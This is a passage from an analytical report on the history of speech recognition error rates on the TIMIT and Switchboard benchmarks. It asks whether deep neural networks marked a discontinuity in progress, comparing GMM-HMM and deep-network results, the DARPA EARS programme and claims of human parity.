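The first deep network was therefore about eight years behind the trend of the 1990s. If the flat years count towards the rate, with 2008 as the last data point, the same 1.7 points took 14 years, which is 0.121 points a year:

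1.4 / 0.121 − 1 ≈ 10.5 years

This is just over the ten-year threshold. Using a logarithmic scale makes little difference, giving answers of about −8 and 11 years. The choice of network matters more. With the 23.5% version, which did best on the development set, the result drops to about six years. The later deep networks make the result at the slow rate less doubtful, but they are not far ahead of the 1990s line.

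| Result | Against the 1994–1998 line | Against the 1994–2008 line |
|---|---|---|
| 23.0% in 2009 | 8 years behind | 10.5 years ahead |
| 20.5% in 2010 | 3 years behind | 30 years ahead |
| 17.7% in 2013 | 1 year ahead | 50 years ahead |

AI Impacts' rule for stalled progress supports the middle column, in which deep networks took four years to bring the field back to the error rate predicted by the 1990s trend. From 2009 to 2013 the PER fell by 1.3 points a year, three times the rate of 1994–1998. Progress then slowed to about 0.6 points a year between 2013 and 2018, when *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka, 2018) reported an average PER of 14.8% for a group of recurrent networks.

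### The old method made the same jump

In 2009 Sainath, Ramabhadran and Picheny of IBM also cut the PER sharply, using Gaussian mixtures. Their paper, *An Exploration of Large Vocabulary Tools for Small Vocabulary Phonetic Recognition*, applied the standard procedure from IBM's large-vocabulary recognisers to TIMIT. Their basic GMM-HMM scored 25.6%, the same as the best such system of 1998. Discriminative training, which adjusts the model to separate the correct transcript from plausible wrong ones, reduced this to 22.7%. That was slightly better than the first deep network, and came 13 years earlier than expected from the slow-rate calculation.

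Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups made similar improvements at about the same time. Their table lists an error rate of 21.7% for a speaker-independent GMM-HMM of this type, citing a 2011 paper from the IBM group. That is better than any deep network in the table that used the traditional inputs, and about one percentage point worse than the best deep networks.

IBM's full procedure also adapts the recogniser to each speaker, partly by correcting for the length of the vocal tract. With adaptation, the 2009 system reached a PER of 20.0%, the lowest reported on TIMIT until then. In a 1979 experiment, people reading phones from pictures of the sound had an error rate of about 15%. *Sparse representation features for speech recognition* (Sainath, Ramabhadran and colleagues, 2010) lowered IBM's PER to 19.0%, and *Exemplar based sparse representation features from TIMIT to LVCSR*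 (2011) lowered it to 18.6%. So a system without deep networks held the overall record in 2009 and 2010, when deep networks were gaining recognition for their TIMIT results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the deep networks, which had no adaptation. But giving them speaker-adapted inputs improved their results little, probably because their hidden layers already removed many of the differences between speakers.

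The IBM results suggest that the TIMIT record stood for so long partly because few laboratories were running their strongest systems on it. One of the adaptation methods dated from 1998, and IBM had been using the general procedure on telephone speech for years. Sainath and colleagues observe that research had concentrated heavily on large vocabularies. Neglect of the test, as well as the difficulty of improving on it, therefore lowered the average rate of improvement over those years, and comparing a new result with that rate exaggerates how far ahead it was. If IBM's 22.7% counts as the speaker-independent record for 2009, the average rate since 1994 becomes 0.227 points a year. The deep network of 2010 is then 8.7 years ahead on a linear scale and almost exactly ten years ahead on a logarithmic one.

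Both groups also warned against reading too much into TIMIT results. Hinton and colleagues write that gains on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to tasks with large vocabularies, less controlled recordings and much more training data. Sainath and colleagues found that an advantage could disappear even within TIMIT. One way of describing the spectrum beat another by 0.7 points in their basic system, but the two were level at 22.7% after speaker adaptation. The new features in IBM's 2011 paper lowered the PER by 0.8 points on TIMIT but the WER by only 0.3 points on broadcast news. The early TIMIT networks also distinguished only 183 states, while recognisers for telephone calls used thousands.

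## Transcribing phone calls before deep networks, 1995–2010

Switchboard's speakers were strangers talking on the telephone, and recognisers made far more mistakes with them than with TIMIT's readers. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes the main collection as more than 2,900 calls among about 550 Americans, each call on a set topic. Its designers meant it for research on speaker identification. The first published attempt to recognise the words, which used only a small part of the collection for training, had a WER of about 78%.

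Callers break off, repeat words and correct themselves in mid-sentence. Telephone lines weaken the lowest and highest frequencies, so Hain and colleagues at Cambridge University used only the band from 125 to 3,800 hertz. The average stretch of speech in their training data lasted 3.4 seconds, too short to measure a line's characteristics reliably, so they had to average over a caller's whole side of the conversation. Even people found the calls hard to transcribe, and many laboratories made their own corrections to the official transcripts.

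The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held yearly public tests on such calls. Laboratories ran their systems on the same new recordings, and NIST scored the output with one program, which accepted variant spellings of words like "uh-huh" and treated every hesitation sound as the same word. The March 2000 test, Hub5'00, later became the standard. About half of its 43,000 words come from Switchboard calls and half from CallHome, a collection of calls between relatives and close friends with no set topic. NIST (2000) lists Cambridge first with a WER of 25.4%, ahead of AT&T at 29.0%, BBN at 29.1%, SRI at 30.2% and Mississippi State University at 49.1%. Cambridge had 19.3% on the Switchboard half, which implies about 31% on CallHome. Later papers often report only the Switchboard half, which can make a system look six points better than its official result.

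### Three results on three tests

IBM's researchers summarise the period with three figures. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, give 43% for 1995, Cambridge's 19.3% for 2000 and IBM's own 15.2% for 2004. For comparison, they cite an estimate of about 4% for human listeners. The logarithmic rates are

ln(43/19.3) / 5 ≈ 0.16 and ln(19.3/15.2) / 4 ≈ 0.06

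or 16% a year up to 2000 and 6% a year after it. On a linear scale the rate fell from 4.7 points a year to one. By this reckoning, progress had slowed by more than half well before deep networks arrived.

But the three figures come from three different sets of recordings. Hub5'00 did not exist in 1995, and IBM's 15.2% is its score on RT'04, the autumn 2004 test. *Babel* (Harper, 2011) reprints the May 2009 version of NIST's history chart, which has separate curves for Switchboard, a second Switchboard collection, mobile-phone calls and the newer Fisher collection. Saon and colleagues' series moves from one of these curves to another.

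Error rates depend heavily on which recordings are used for testing. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of 15.2% on RT'04, 16.1% on RT03S, the spring 2003 test, and 13.0% on the calls IBM used for development. That 3.1-point range equals about three years of progress at one point a year. Cambridge's error rates also varied between test sets. In *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard System* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002), the same recogniser scores 16.4% on the Switchboard calls of Hub5'00 and 19.8% on new Switchboard calls from the 2002 test.

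Changes in the tests could also hide progress. Cambridge's official WER fell only from 25.4% in 2000 to 23.9% in 2002, but NIST had added mobile-phone calls in between, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *CUED HTK Large Vocabulary Recognition Systems*. When Woodland and colleagues ran both years' systems on the same mixed set of calls, the WER fell from 28.3% to 24.2%, a drop of 4.1 points instead of 1.5.

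Comparisons on a fixed test are therefore more reliable, and there are four. In the earliest, Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2000) ran Cambridge's 2000 system on the calls from the 1998 test. Two others come from Effective Affordable Reusable Speech-to-Text (EARS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2002. EARS used the same "progress test" of Fisher calls each year, and its organisers withheld the transcripts so that nobody could adjust a system to them. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) gives the scores.

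| Period | Systems compared | Test | Change in WER | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | Cambridge's own | NIST's 1998 test | 11% fewer errors | 6% a year |
| 2000–2002 | Cambridge's own | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 19.3% to 16.4% | 8% a year |
| 2002–2003 | BBN's, then the best in EARS | EARS progress test | 27.8% to 17.4% | 47% |
| 2003–2004 | The best of 2003, then IBM's | RT03S | 20.4% to 16.1% | 24% |

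Each row has a weakness. BBN's system was not the best of 2002, since Cambridge had won that year's public test by a statistically significant margin, so the 47% overstates the record's rate of improvement. By 2004 the RT03S calls were available for development, which may have helped IBM. But even if the record did not improve between 2002 and 2003, the second and fourth rows together average 10% a year from 2000 to 2004, compared with 6% in Saon and colleagues' series. The first row suggests that the slowdown in that series began before 2000. Most of the fall from 43% probably came by 1998, and progress then sped up again under EARS.

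### What lowered the error rate

Part of the improvement came from more training data, with diminishing returns. When Cambridge tripled its training recordings from 20 hours, the WER fell by more than four points, and tripling them again lowered it by only another 1.6. EARS collected about 2,000 hours of Fisher calls by paying volunteers a modest sum to phone in and talk to one another, and it accepted quick, less careful transcripts. Chen and colleagues found that going from 360 to 2,100 hours reduced the WER of one of their simpler systems from 30.2% to 25.9%. About half of this reduction came from the sound models and half from the language model, which learned from the transcripts. They judged that the extra data helped about as much as all their improvements in method since 2003.

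Discriminative training, which had also helped IBM on TIMIT, was the most important change of method. Cambridge's version, called minimum phone error training, adjusts the Gaussian mixtures to maximise

F = Σ_r Σ_s P(s | O_r) × A(s, s_r)

Here O_r is a training recording, s_r its correct transcript and s any sentence the recogniser might produce. P is the probability the recogniser gives s, and A is the number of phones in the correct transcript minus the number of phone errors in s. If a ten-phone recording has only two plausible transcripts, the correct one with a probability of 0.6 and one with three phone errors with a probability of 0.4, it contributes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. Raising the probability of the correct transcript to 0.8 increases the contribution to 9.4. In Woodland and colleagues' experiments with 265 hours of speech, training this way reduced the WER on the 1998 test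 from 45.6% to 40.8%. An earlier discriminative method, which Woodland and Povey believed they had applied on a larger scale than anyone before, had reached 41.8%.

IBM extended the idea to the inputs. Its program compares each frame with 100,000 Gaussian curves, turns the results for that frame and its neighbours into a list of 700,000 numbers, and learns to compress that list into a small correction to the frame. Together with the Cambridge method, this lowered the WER on RT03S from 20.6% to 19.2%. Chen and colleagues call IBM's method the single most important development in their system. They also note that, like a neural network, it learns a non-linear transformation of the input.

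Speaker adaptation requires repeated passes over the recording. A recogniser first makes a rough transcript, uses it to estimate how the caller's voice differs from the average, and then transcribes the call again with models adjusted to that voice. In tests by Hain and colleagues, correcting for vocal tract length by stretching or compressing the frequency scale reduced the WER from 42.1% to 38.0% when applied in both training and testing. IBM's 2004 system made three passes on RT'04. The WER was 26.7% after the first, which made no adjustment for the speaker, 18.8% after the second and 16.4% after the third. A larger language model and a final choice among the remaining alternatives brought it to 15.2%. A laboratory that used the same kind of Gaussian mixtures but stopped after the first pass would have had a baseline 11.5 points worse than the record.

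Finally, laboratories combined several recognisers, which helps when they make different mistakes. Cambridge's 2002 entry used six, with WERs between 17.2% and 18.8% on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00. For each stretch of speech, a program pooled the probabilities that the six gave to each candidate word and chose the most probable, which brought the WER down to 16.4%. On a processor of the time, the whole procedure took 320 times as long as the recording, or about 13 days for one hour of speech.

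EARS therefore also limited computing time, and some of its progress does not show in the record error rates. On the 2003 progress test, the best real-time system had a WER of 25.9%, 8.5 points worse than the best system without a time limit. On RT'04, IBM's real-time system scored 19.0%, only 3.8 points behind its main entry, which could take ten times as long as the recording.

### Neural networks in the 2004 test

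One of the leading recognisers of 2004 already contained large neural networks. SRI, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley and the University of Washington (UW) built it together. *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006) describes how it worked.

1. One network received nine frames, about a tenth of a second of sound. Another looked at how the energy in each frequency band changed over half a second. Both estimated the probability of each phone.
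2. A program averaged the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever network was more certain.
3. It took their logarithms, compressed them into a shorter list, and added this list to the usual numbers for the frame.
4. Gaussian mixtures scored the longer list in the normal way.

The networks supplied extra inputs to the Gaussian mixtures, whereas in a DNN-HMM the network replaces the mixtures. They were also shallow and very wide, typically with a single hidden layer of 10,000 to 20,000 units. The four main networks, two for men and two for women, had about eight million weights each, and the team trained them on about 2,000 hours of calls. The team first expected the training to take 18 months, but shortened it by using faster software and only part of the data in the early rounds.

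The added inputs reduced the WER on RT'04 from 20.3% to 18.3%, a relative reduction of about 10%. The relative improvement was more than twice as large for women's calls as for men's, which Stolcke and colleagues could not explain. At 6% a year, the gain equals 1.7 years of progress. IBM scored 15.2% on the same test without neural networks, three points better. By 2004 researchers knew that neural networks trained on thousands of hours could improve a full telephone recogniser. They had not shown that a network could replace the Gaussian mixtures, or that more layers would help.

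### The end of EARS

EARS was meant to run until 2007 and to reduce errors on telephone calls to a fifth in five years, which required removing about 27% of the remaining errors every year. From the 2002 baseline of 27.8%, the targets on the progress test were 22.2% for 2003, 15.6% for 2004, 10.0% for 2005 and 5.6% for 2007. The 2007 target was close to the estimated human error rate, and the participants were already discussing how to score words on which human transcribers disagree. The participants beat the 2003 target by almost five percentage points, but in February 2004 Woodland called the later targets "extremely challenging", and DARPA had made continued funding depend on meeting them.

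Chen and colleagues date the programme from 2002 to 2004, so it ended before achieving most of its planned reduction. The last public test on English phone calls took place in October 2004, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, and the tests in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings. Laboratories could still use the old recordings, but they no longer had a shared deadline or new calls on which to compare their best systems.

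### Fortner's flat line

Robert Fortner wrote in *Rest in Peas* (May 2010) that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%. He cited NIST's chart and wrote that more data and computing power had made no difference, that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006, and that DARPA had withdrawn once accuracy stopped improving. The essay circulated widely. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated its main claim in *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* on Coding Horror. His post also mentions a poem that dictation software garbled in 2004 but got all but two words right in 2008.

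The most telling reply came from Mark Bahner, a reader of EconLog (2010), who noticed that Fortner had reproduced only the chart's Switchboard curve, which stops in 2002, and left out the curve for conversational speech, which falls until 2004. A curve that ends in 2002 can hardly show a plateau since 2001. Cambridge's error rate on the same Switchboard calls also fell, from 18.3% in 2001 to 16.4% in 2002. IBM's experiment with 2,100 hours shows that Fortner was also wrong about the data, and he wrongly dated NIST's last test to 2002.

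Other critics objected that Fortner had mixed up different tasks. *Rest in Peas*, a forum post about the essay (kmaclean, 2010), quotes Jeff Foley of Nuance, which makes the Dragon dictation software. Foley argued that dictation by one known speaker into a close microphone was far more accurate than 80%, and that conversation between several people was a separate problem, which Dragon did not claim to solve. This is true, but it does not answer Fortner's point about conversation. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, Roberto Pieraccini, the chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, disputed Fortner's account of the funding. He argued that the attacks of September 2001 had changed the agencies' priorities, and that DARPA had moved its money to GALE, a large project for interpreting speech and text in many languages. DARPA also began EARS a year after the supposed plateau,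 which fits poorly with Fortner's account.

Fortner's view is better supported for the years after 2004. Saon and colleagues call that year's evaluation the height of technological development for systems based on Gaussian mixtures, and their history moves directly from it to deep networks. One source of earlier gains, more data, had certainly run out. IBM used 2,100 hours of calls in 2004 and 1,975 hours in 2015, when the largest public collection of conversational speech had about 2,300. More data had accounted for about half of IBM's improvement in its last year under EARS, so progress probably slowed after 2004, even if new methods kept arriving at the same rate.

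The plateau thus has two parts. From 2001 to 2004, it is an artefact of a curve that ended early and tests that became harder. From 2005 to 2010, progress probably did slow, at least partly because of the loss of funding and new data, but the size of the slowdown is unknown because there were no yearly tests. A flat line for those years would mostly reflect the missing tests, so it is weak evidence that Gaussian mixtures had reached their limit.

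This uncertainty affects how good a result in 2011 had to be to count as a ten-year discontinuity. If the record really stayed at 15.2% from 2004 to 2010, the threshold depends on how those flat years are treated. If they count towards the rate of improvement, the rate since 2000 falls to 2.4% a year, and a WER of about 11.7% on comparable calls would be enough. Under AI Impacts' rule for stalled progress, the rate stays at 6% a year, but the result would also have to make up the seven years since 2004, which would take a WER of about 5.5%. Both thresholds are calculated from the 15.2% record. On the Switchboard half of Hub5'00, Cambridge had already reached 16.4% in 2002, so a later system could beat the familiar 19.3% by almost three points without setting a record.

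## Transcribing phone calls with deep networks, 2011–2021

In August 2011 Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a deep network made a third fewer errors transcribing phone calls than the company's comparable older system. The network's error rate was 18.5%, worse than the 15.2% that IBM had reached on similar calls in 2004.

### The experiment of 2011

The team trained two recognisers on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls. One was a GMM-HMM with 9,304 states, refined by discriminative training. The other used a network with seven hidden layers to score the states. Everything else was the same, including the language model, which drew on transcripts of 2,000 hours of Fisher calls. Both processed each call once, without adapting to the speaker. On the Fisher half of RT03S, the spring 2003 test, the network cut the WER from 27.4% to 18.5%.

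Later that year, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, by Seide, Li and colleagues, gave the error rate after each step in building the network.

| System | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | RT03S, Fisher half |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer and one frame of input | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| Five neighbouring frames added on each side | 22.4% | 25.7% |
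| Same number of weights, arranged in seven layers | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| Training frames relabelled | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| Small weights set to zero | 16.1% | 18.5% |

The simplest network was worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding neighbouring frames to its input removed 14% of its errors on Hub5'00, nearly twice the benefit that mixtures get from those frames. Depth contributed the most. Rearranging about 45 million weights from one layer of 4,634 units into seven layers of 2,048 lowered the WER by 5.3 points, more than half of the total drop from 26.0% to 16.1%. Widening the single layer to 16,000 units still left the WER at 22.1%, which may help explain why SRI's very wide networks of 2004 had brought only a modest gain. Going beyond seven layers hardly helped, as networks with nine and eleven layers both had a WER of 17.0%.

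In two final refinements, the team used the network to relabel the training frames, which the GMM-HMM had originally labeled, and then set about two thirds of the network's weights to zero, leaving 15 million. Pretraining had supplied roughly half of the gain on TIMIT but made little difference here: a seven-layer network that started from random weights was only 0.3 points worse. Training took about 20 passes through the data and about 30 days of processing.

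The team made its choices on the Hub5'00 calls and kept RT03S for the final measurement, so the reported gain does not come from tuning to the test. The researchers learned afterwards that 36 of the 40 Hub5'00 speakers also appear in other conversations in the training data. RT03S has no such overlap, and errors fell about as much there (33%) as on Hub5'00 (32%), so the network had not merely learned the test speakers' voices. On four less closely matched sets of recordings, including voicemail and teleconferences, errors fell by 22–28%.

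### The baseline and the record

Microsoft's 27.4% was a respectable baseline for a single pass without adaptation, close to the 26.7% that IBM's 2004 system reached after its first pass. But speaker adaptation and other refinements helped the mixtures more than they helped the network. The next table shows this on Hub5'00, for a network without the relabelling and zeroed weights.

| Refinements in use | Gaussian mixtures | Seven-layer network | Errors removed |
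|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 17.0% | 41% |
| Compressed inputs for both, discriminative training for the mixtures | 23.6% | 17.1% | 28% |
| The same, with speaker adaptation for both | 20.4% | 16.4% | 20% |

Nearly the same network removed either two fifths or one fifth of the errors, depending on the baseline. Correcting for vocal tract length lowered the mixtures' error rate by 2.1 points but the network's by only 0.3. To the researchers' surprise, the deep network had already learned to compensate for much of the difference between speakers' vocal tracts. Making some of the older techniques unnecessary is a real advantage, but it is counted as a gain in accuracy when the baseline is unadapted.

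In their 2013 review, Deng and colleagues reported a fall in error from 23% to 13%. The 23% was probably this unadapted baseline of 23.6%, or a similar one. Cambridge had reached 16.4% on the same calls in 2002.

Microsoft also had a more elaborate GMM-HMM, which was trained on about seven times as much speech and used speaker adaptation and a vote among several recognisers. Its error rate on the Fisher half of RT03S was 18.6%. The network matched that rate in one pass, with 309 hours of training speech and about a seventh as many parameters.

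It was not a record, however. Seide and colleagues cited results of around 17–18% from other laboratories on newer, similar calls, and IBM's 2004 system had scored 16.1% on the whole of RT03S. The Fisher half is probably easier, because every IBM system with results for both halves in 2021 did better on it, so IBM's lead in 2004 was probably larger than the difference between these figures. With speaker adaptation, the network improved to 16.9% on RT03S and 15.5% on Hub5'00. The second figure is slightly better than Cambridge's from nine years earlier, but IBM had reported results for its stronger 2004 system on newer calls. Neither score is close to the 11.7% or the 5.5% that a ten-year discontinuity would have required in 2011 under the two ways of treating the flat years.

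The matched comparison can still be expressed in years of prior progress. Using IBM's series from 19.3% in 2000 to 15.2% in 2004, the gain is worth

ln(27.4/18.5) / 0.0597 ≈ 6.6 years on a logarithmic scale, and

8.9 / 1.025 ≈ 8.7 years on a linear scale.

Both are below ten, even though the calculation starts from Microsoft's own baseline and makes no deduction for elapsed time. That series also mixes recordings. The comparisons on fixed tests gave a faster rate for the same four years, about 10% a year, at which the gain equals 3.9 years of progress. Progress in a single year could be faster still. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reported an error rate of 13.5% on the EARS progress test, better than the programme's 2004 target of 15.6%. The system made 22.8% fewer errors than the team's 2003 system,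 and at that pace a one-third reduction takes about a year and a half.

The result exceeds the threshold only if the flat years are counted. With them, the rate is 2.4% a year and the same gain is worth 16 years. But that figure divides an improvement over an ordinary baseline by the rate at which the record improved, and there was no improvement over the record itself.

### Ten years of new records

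Other laboratories soon built on Microsoft's result. In 2015 Saon and colleagues at IBM wrote that deep networks had allowed several groups to reach error rates of 12–14% on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00 with much simpler systems than the leaders of 2004 had needed. The error rates they list include 12.6% from Karel Veselý's group in 2013 and 10.4% from IBM in 2014, both from systems trained only on the Switchboard calls. Their own system reached 8.0%.

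A year later, *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 6.6%. Microsoft followed in October 2016 with 5.8% or 5.9%, depending on the version of its paper. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported 5.1%, which IBM equalled before the end of the year. The record then fell more slowly. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported 4.3%, using a combination of four recognisers.

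Part of the improvement came from new kinds of network. Convolutional networks, which engineers borrowed from image recognition, detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture of the sound's frequencies. They make different mistakes from recurrent networks, so averaging the scores of the two kinds lowers the error rate. In IBM's 2016 system, three networks with error rates between 9.0% and 9.4% had an error rate of 8.6% when combined.

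The rest of IBM's drop to 6.6% that year came from the language model, which the 2011 experiment had not changed. IBM enlarged its vocabulary and added neural language models, which generalise better than counts of short word sequences. In Microsoft's 2016 system, neural language models lowered the WER from 7.4% to 5.9%. The error rates of those years therefore reflect at least two successive replacements, and the second, in the language model, had little to do with how a recogniser scores sounds. IBM's 2021 recognisers also do without the hidden Markov model and the pronouncing dictionary. They turn sound directly into fragments of words, though a separate language model still improves the result.

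Additional recorded speech contributed little to the fall in errors, unlike in the EARS years. The leading systems from 2015 onwards were trained on about 2,000 hours of calls, roughly what IBM had used in 2004. Tüske and colleagues also trained recognisers on only the 300 hours of Switchboard calls, much as Seide's team had done. Their error rates were 5.0% on Hub5'00, compared with 15.5% for the adapted network of 2011, and 6.0% on the Fisher half of RT03S, compared with 16.9%. Errors thus fell by 10–11% a year for ten years with nearly the same amount of training speech.

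### Extending the trend of 2000–2004

If errors had kept falling by 6% a year from IBM's 15.2%, the WER t years after 2004 would have been

15.2 × e^(−0.0597t)

This gives 7.9% for 2015 and 7.0% for 2017. The table sets the best published scores on Hub5'00 beside that line.

| Year | Best score | Extended trend | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 15.5% | 10.0% | 7 years behind |
| 2013 | 12.6% | 8.9% | 6 years behind |
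| 2014 | 10.4% | 8.4% | 4 years behind |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 7.9% | level |
| 2016 | 5.8% | 7.4% | 4 years ahead |
| 2017 | 5.1% | 7.0% | 5 years ahead |
| 2021 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 4 years ahead |

On these figures, deep networks took four years to bring error rates back to the earlier trend, much as they had on TIMIT. The lowest recorded error rate then moved ahead of that trend, but never by as much as ten years. The sharpest change was in the rate of improvement. Errors fell by about 19% a year between 2011 and 2017, three times the earlier rate, and then by 4% a year until 2021.

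Using a different earlier rate of improvement can reverse this result. If the rate is taken from the flat years, the trend line falls by only 2.4% a year from 15.2% in 2010 and predicts 12.9% for 2017. The actual 2017 score of 5.1% was then 39 years early, and the record was already more than ten years ahead of the trend in 2014. At the 10% a year found on fixed tests, 5.1% was due in 2015, so the 2017 record came two years late.

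Neither of these alternatives is very convincing. The slow rate mostly reflects a lack of public tests, and the fast one holds only if laboratories could have kept up the pace of EARS without its funding and new data. The 6% line lies between them, although its two endpoints come from different recordings.

### The same calls in 2004 and 2017

The table has a related weakness, because its line starts from a score on RT'04 while the later scores come from Hub5'00. *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Saon, 2017) charts progress on Hub5'00 and marks the points for 1993, 1995 and 2004 as exceptions because they come from other test sets.

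In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) were worried about fitting their system too closely to Hub5'00, so they also tested it on RT'02, RT'03 and RT'04, which had been out of use for more than a decade. Its error rate on RT'04 was 7.7%. IBM's error rate in 2004 was 15.2% on what is almost certainly the same test, since the name and the laboratory are the same and Saon co-wrote both papers. The scoring may differ slightly. The official RT'04 transcripts put full stops in abbreviations such as "T. V.", and before IBM removed these the 2017 error rate was 8.0%.

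| Recordings | Earlier score | Later score | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT'04 | 15.2% in 2004 | 7.7% in 2017 | 5.2% |
| RT'04 | 15.2% in 2004 | 5.2% in 2021 | 6.3% |
| RT03S, both halves | 16.1% in 2004 | 8.0% in 2017 | 5.4% |
| Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 19.3% in 2000 | 5.1% in 2017 | 7.8% |

On RT'04, the lead over the old trend almost disappears. The 2017 score of 7.7% is about a year and a half behind the 6% line, and the 2021 score of 5.2% is one year ahead of it. Results are similar on Hub5'00, which has a longer series. Cambridge reduced its errors there by 8% a year between 2000 and 2002, and a line through those two scores predicts 4.8% for 2017, close to the actual 5.1%. Two scores are a weak basis for a 15-year forecast, but the agreement makes a large permanent jump unlikely.

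These averages don't show when the errors fell. Errors fell by nearly 10% a year from 2010 to 2017, assuming the best possible score on RT'04 was still about 15.2% in 2010. That is much faster than in the years just before, but no faster than the 10% a year that laboratories achieved on fixed tests between 2000 and 2004. This suggests that deep networks ended a slow period and restored the pace of the EARS years, this time without a large increase in training data.

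Hub5'00 probably overstates the later pace of improvement. Researchers had used the same two hours of calls to compare systems for years, and most of the speakers also appear in the training data. IBM's 2017 system had an error rate of 5.5% there, but between 7.7% and 8.3% on the three older tests and 10.3% on the CallHome half. Saon and his co-authors considered about 8% more realistic.

### How many errors people make

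IBM's papers of 2015 and 2016 gave the human error rate on Switchboard as about 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, found that the source usually cited for this number credits it to a "personal communication" and no published measurement. They measured human error themselves by adding the Hub5'00 calls to one of the batches of recordings that Microsoft sent to a commercial transcription company every week, without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each segment and a second corrected the result. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard half and 11.3% on the CallHome half.

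Microsoft's recogniser had a word error rate of 5.9% on the Switchboard half of the test and 11.1% on the other half. On the Switchboard half, which has more than 21,000 words, it made about a dozen fewer errors than the human transcribers. Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity, the first such result for conversational speech.

IBM then asked another transcription company, Appen, to repeat the measurement more carefully. Three transcribers worked independently, listening to each recording three or four times, and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out another difference, which is that IBM's transcribers knew they were taking part in an experiment. Choosing the best transcriber favours the human side, but the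 other two also had lower error rates on Switchboard than Microsoft's 5.9%, at 5.2% and 5.6% after checking.

The two measurements differ far more on CallHome, where the transcribers in IBM's test had error rates of 6.8% to 7.8%. Omitted words may explain the difference. Microsoft's transcribers left out 6.5% of the CallHome words, twice as many as the recogniser did, but they wrote a wrong word only 4.1% of the time, against 6.5% for the recogniser. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to omit words they are unsure of, or that transcribers have to work quickly. Much of the apparent parity on CallHome therefore came from words the transcribers skipped, and more careful transcribers skipped fewer.

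IBM rejected Microsoft's claim of human parity because its own measurements of human accuracy differed and because some speakers in the test also appeared in the training data. In its 2017 paper, Microsoft took the more moderate position that human accuracy varies with how much effort the transcribers make. By then its system had matched IBM's best transcriber on the Switchboard half of the test, with a word error rate of 5.1%, but was still three points worse on CallHome.

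The gap narrowed further by 2021, though not on every test. IBM's recognisers beat its best transcriber on the Switchboard half, with error rates of 4.3% and 5.1% respectively, and drew level on CallHome at 6.8%. People remained slightly ahead on RT'02, with 6.0% against 6.3%, and on RT'04, with 4.7% against 5.2%. The gap was wider on RT03S, where the human rate was 4.5% and the recognisers scored 7.2% on one half and 5.9% on the other. The year in which machines caught up with people on phone calls therefore depends on which calls are used and how carefully the people transcribed them.

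In 2015 Saon and colleagues at IBM extrapolated from past progress and predicted human accuracy on this test "within the next decade". Their error rate was 8.0%, and they took the human rate to be 4%. Closing that gap in ten years would have required a fall of 6.9% a year, only a little faster than in 2000–2004. They also expected to need several orders of magnitude more training data, which turned out to be wrong. In 2016, with the error rate at 6.6%, they thought further gains would be considerably harder. Microsoft reached 5.1%, the revised human figure, in 2017, two years after the original prediction. Saon and colleagues had thus expected progress at about the old pace, or slower, just as errors on Hub5'00 were falling fastest.

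### Errors in the test itself

By 2021, a large share of the remaining errors on Hub5'00 came from the official transcripts and scoring rules. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to check the transcripts against the recordings. Most of the corrections restored contractions, because a conversion program had expanded every one, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said. The researchers also changed the scoring rules so that leaving out an "uh-huh" no longer counts as an error. With these changes, the output of IBM's 2021 system had a word error rate of 2.3% instead of 4.3%.

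On a logarithmic scale, this change of scoring equals ten years of progress at the 2000–2004 rate, even though the recogniser was the same. Percentage reductions are therefore a poor measure of progress near the floor of a test. A rough correction is to subtract two points from every score for errors that no recogniser could avoid. The 2017 record on Hub5'00 is then eight years ahead of the old trend instead of five, while the RT'04 score stays within a year of it. The right correction for the older scores is unknown, but subtracting two points does not produce a ten-year lead on either test.

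The corrected transcripts also allow a fairer comparison with commercial services. Early in 2022, a human transcription service that charged $1.25 a minute had an error rate of 4.8%, and one that charged $2.75 had a rate of 4.3%. Microsoft's commercial recogniser, which cost about three cents a minute, had a rate of 4.5%, and Amazon's had 5.0%. IBM's research system made about half as many errors as the better human service, though it had the advantage of being given the start and end of each stretch of speech.

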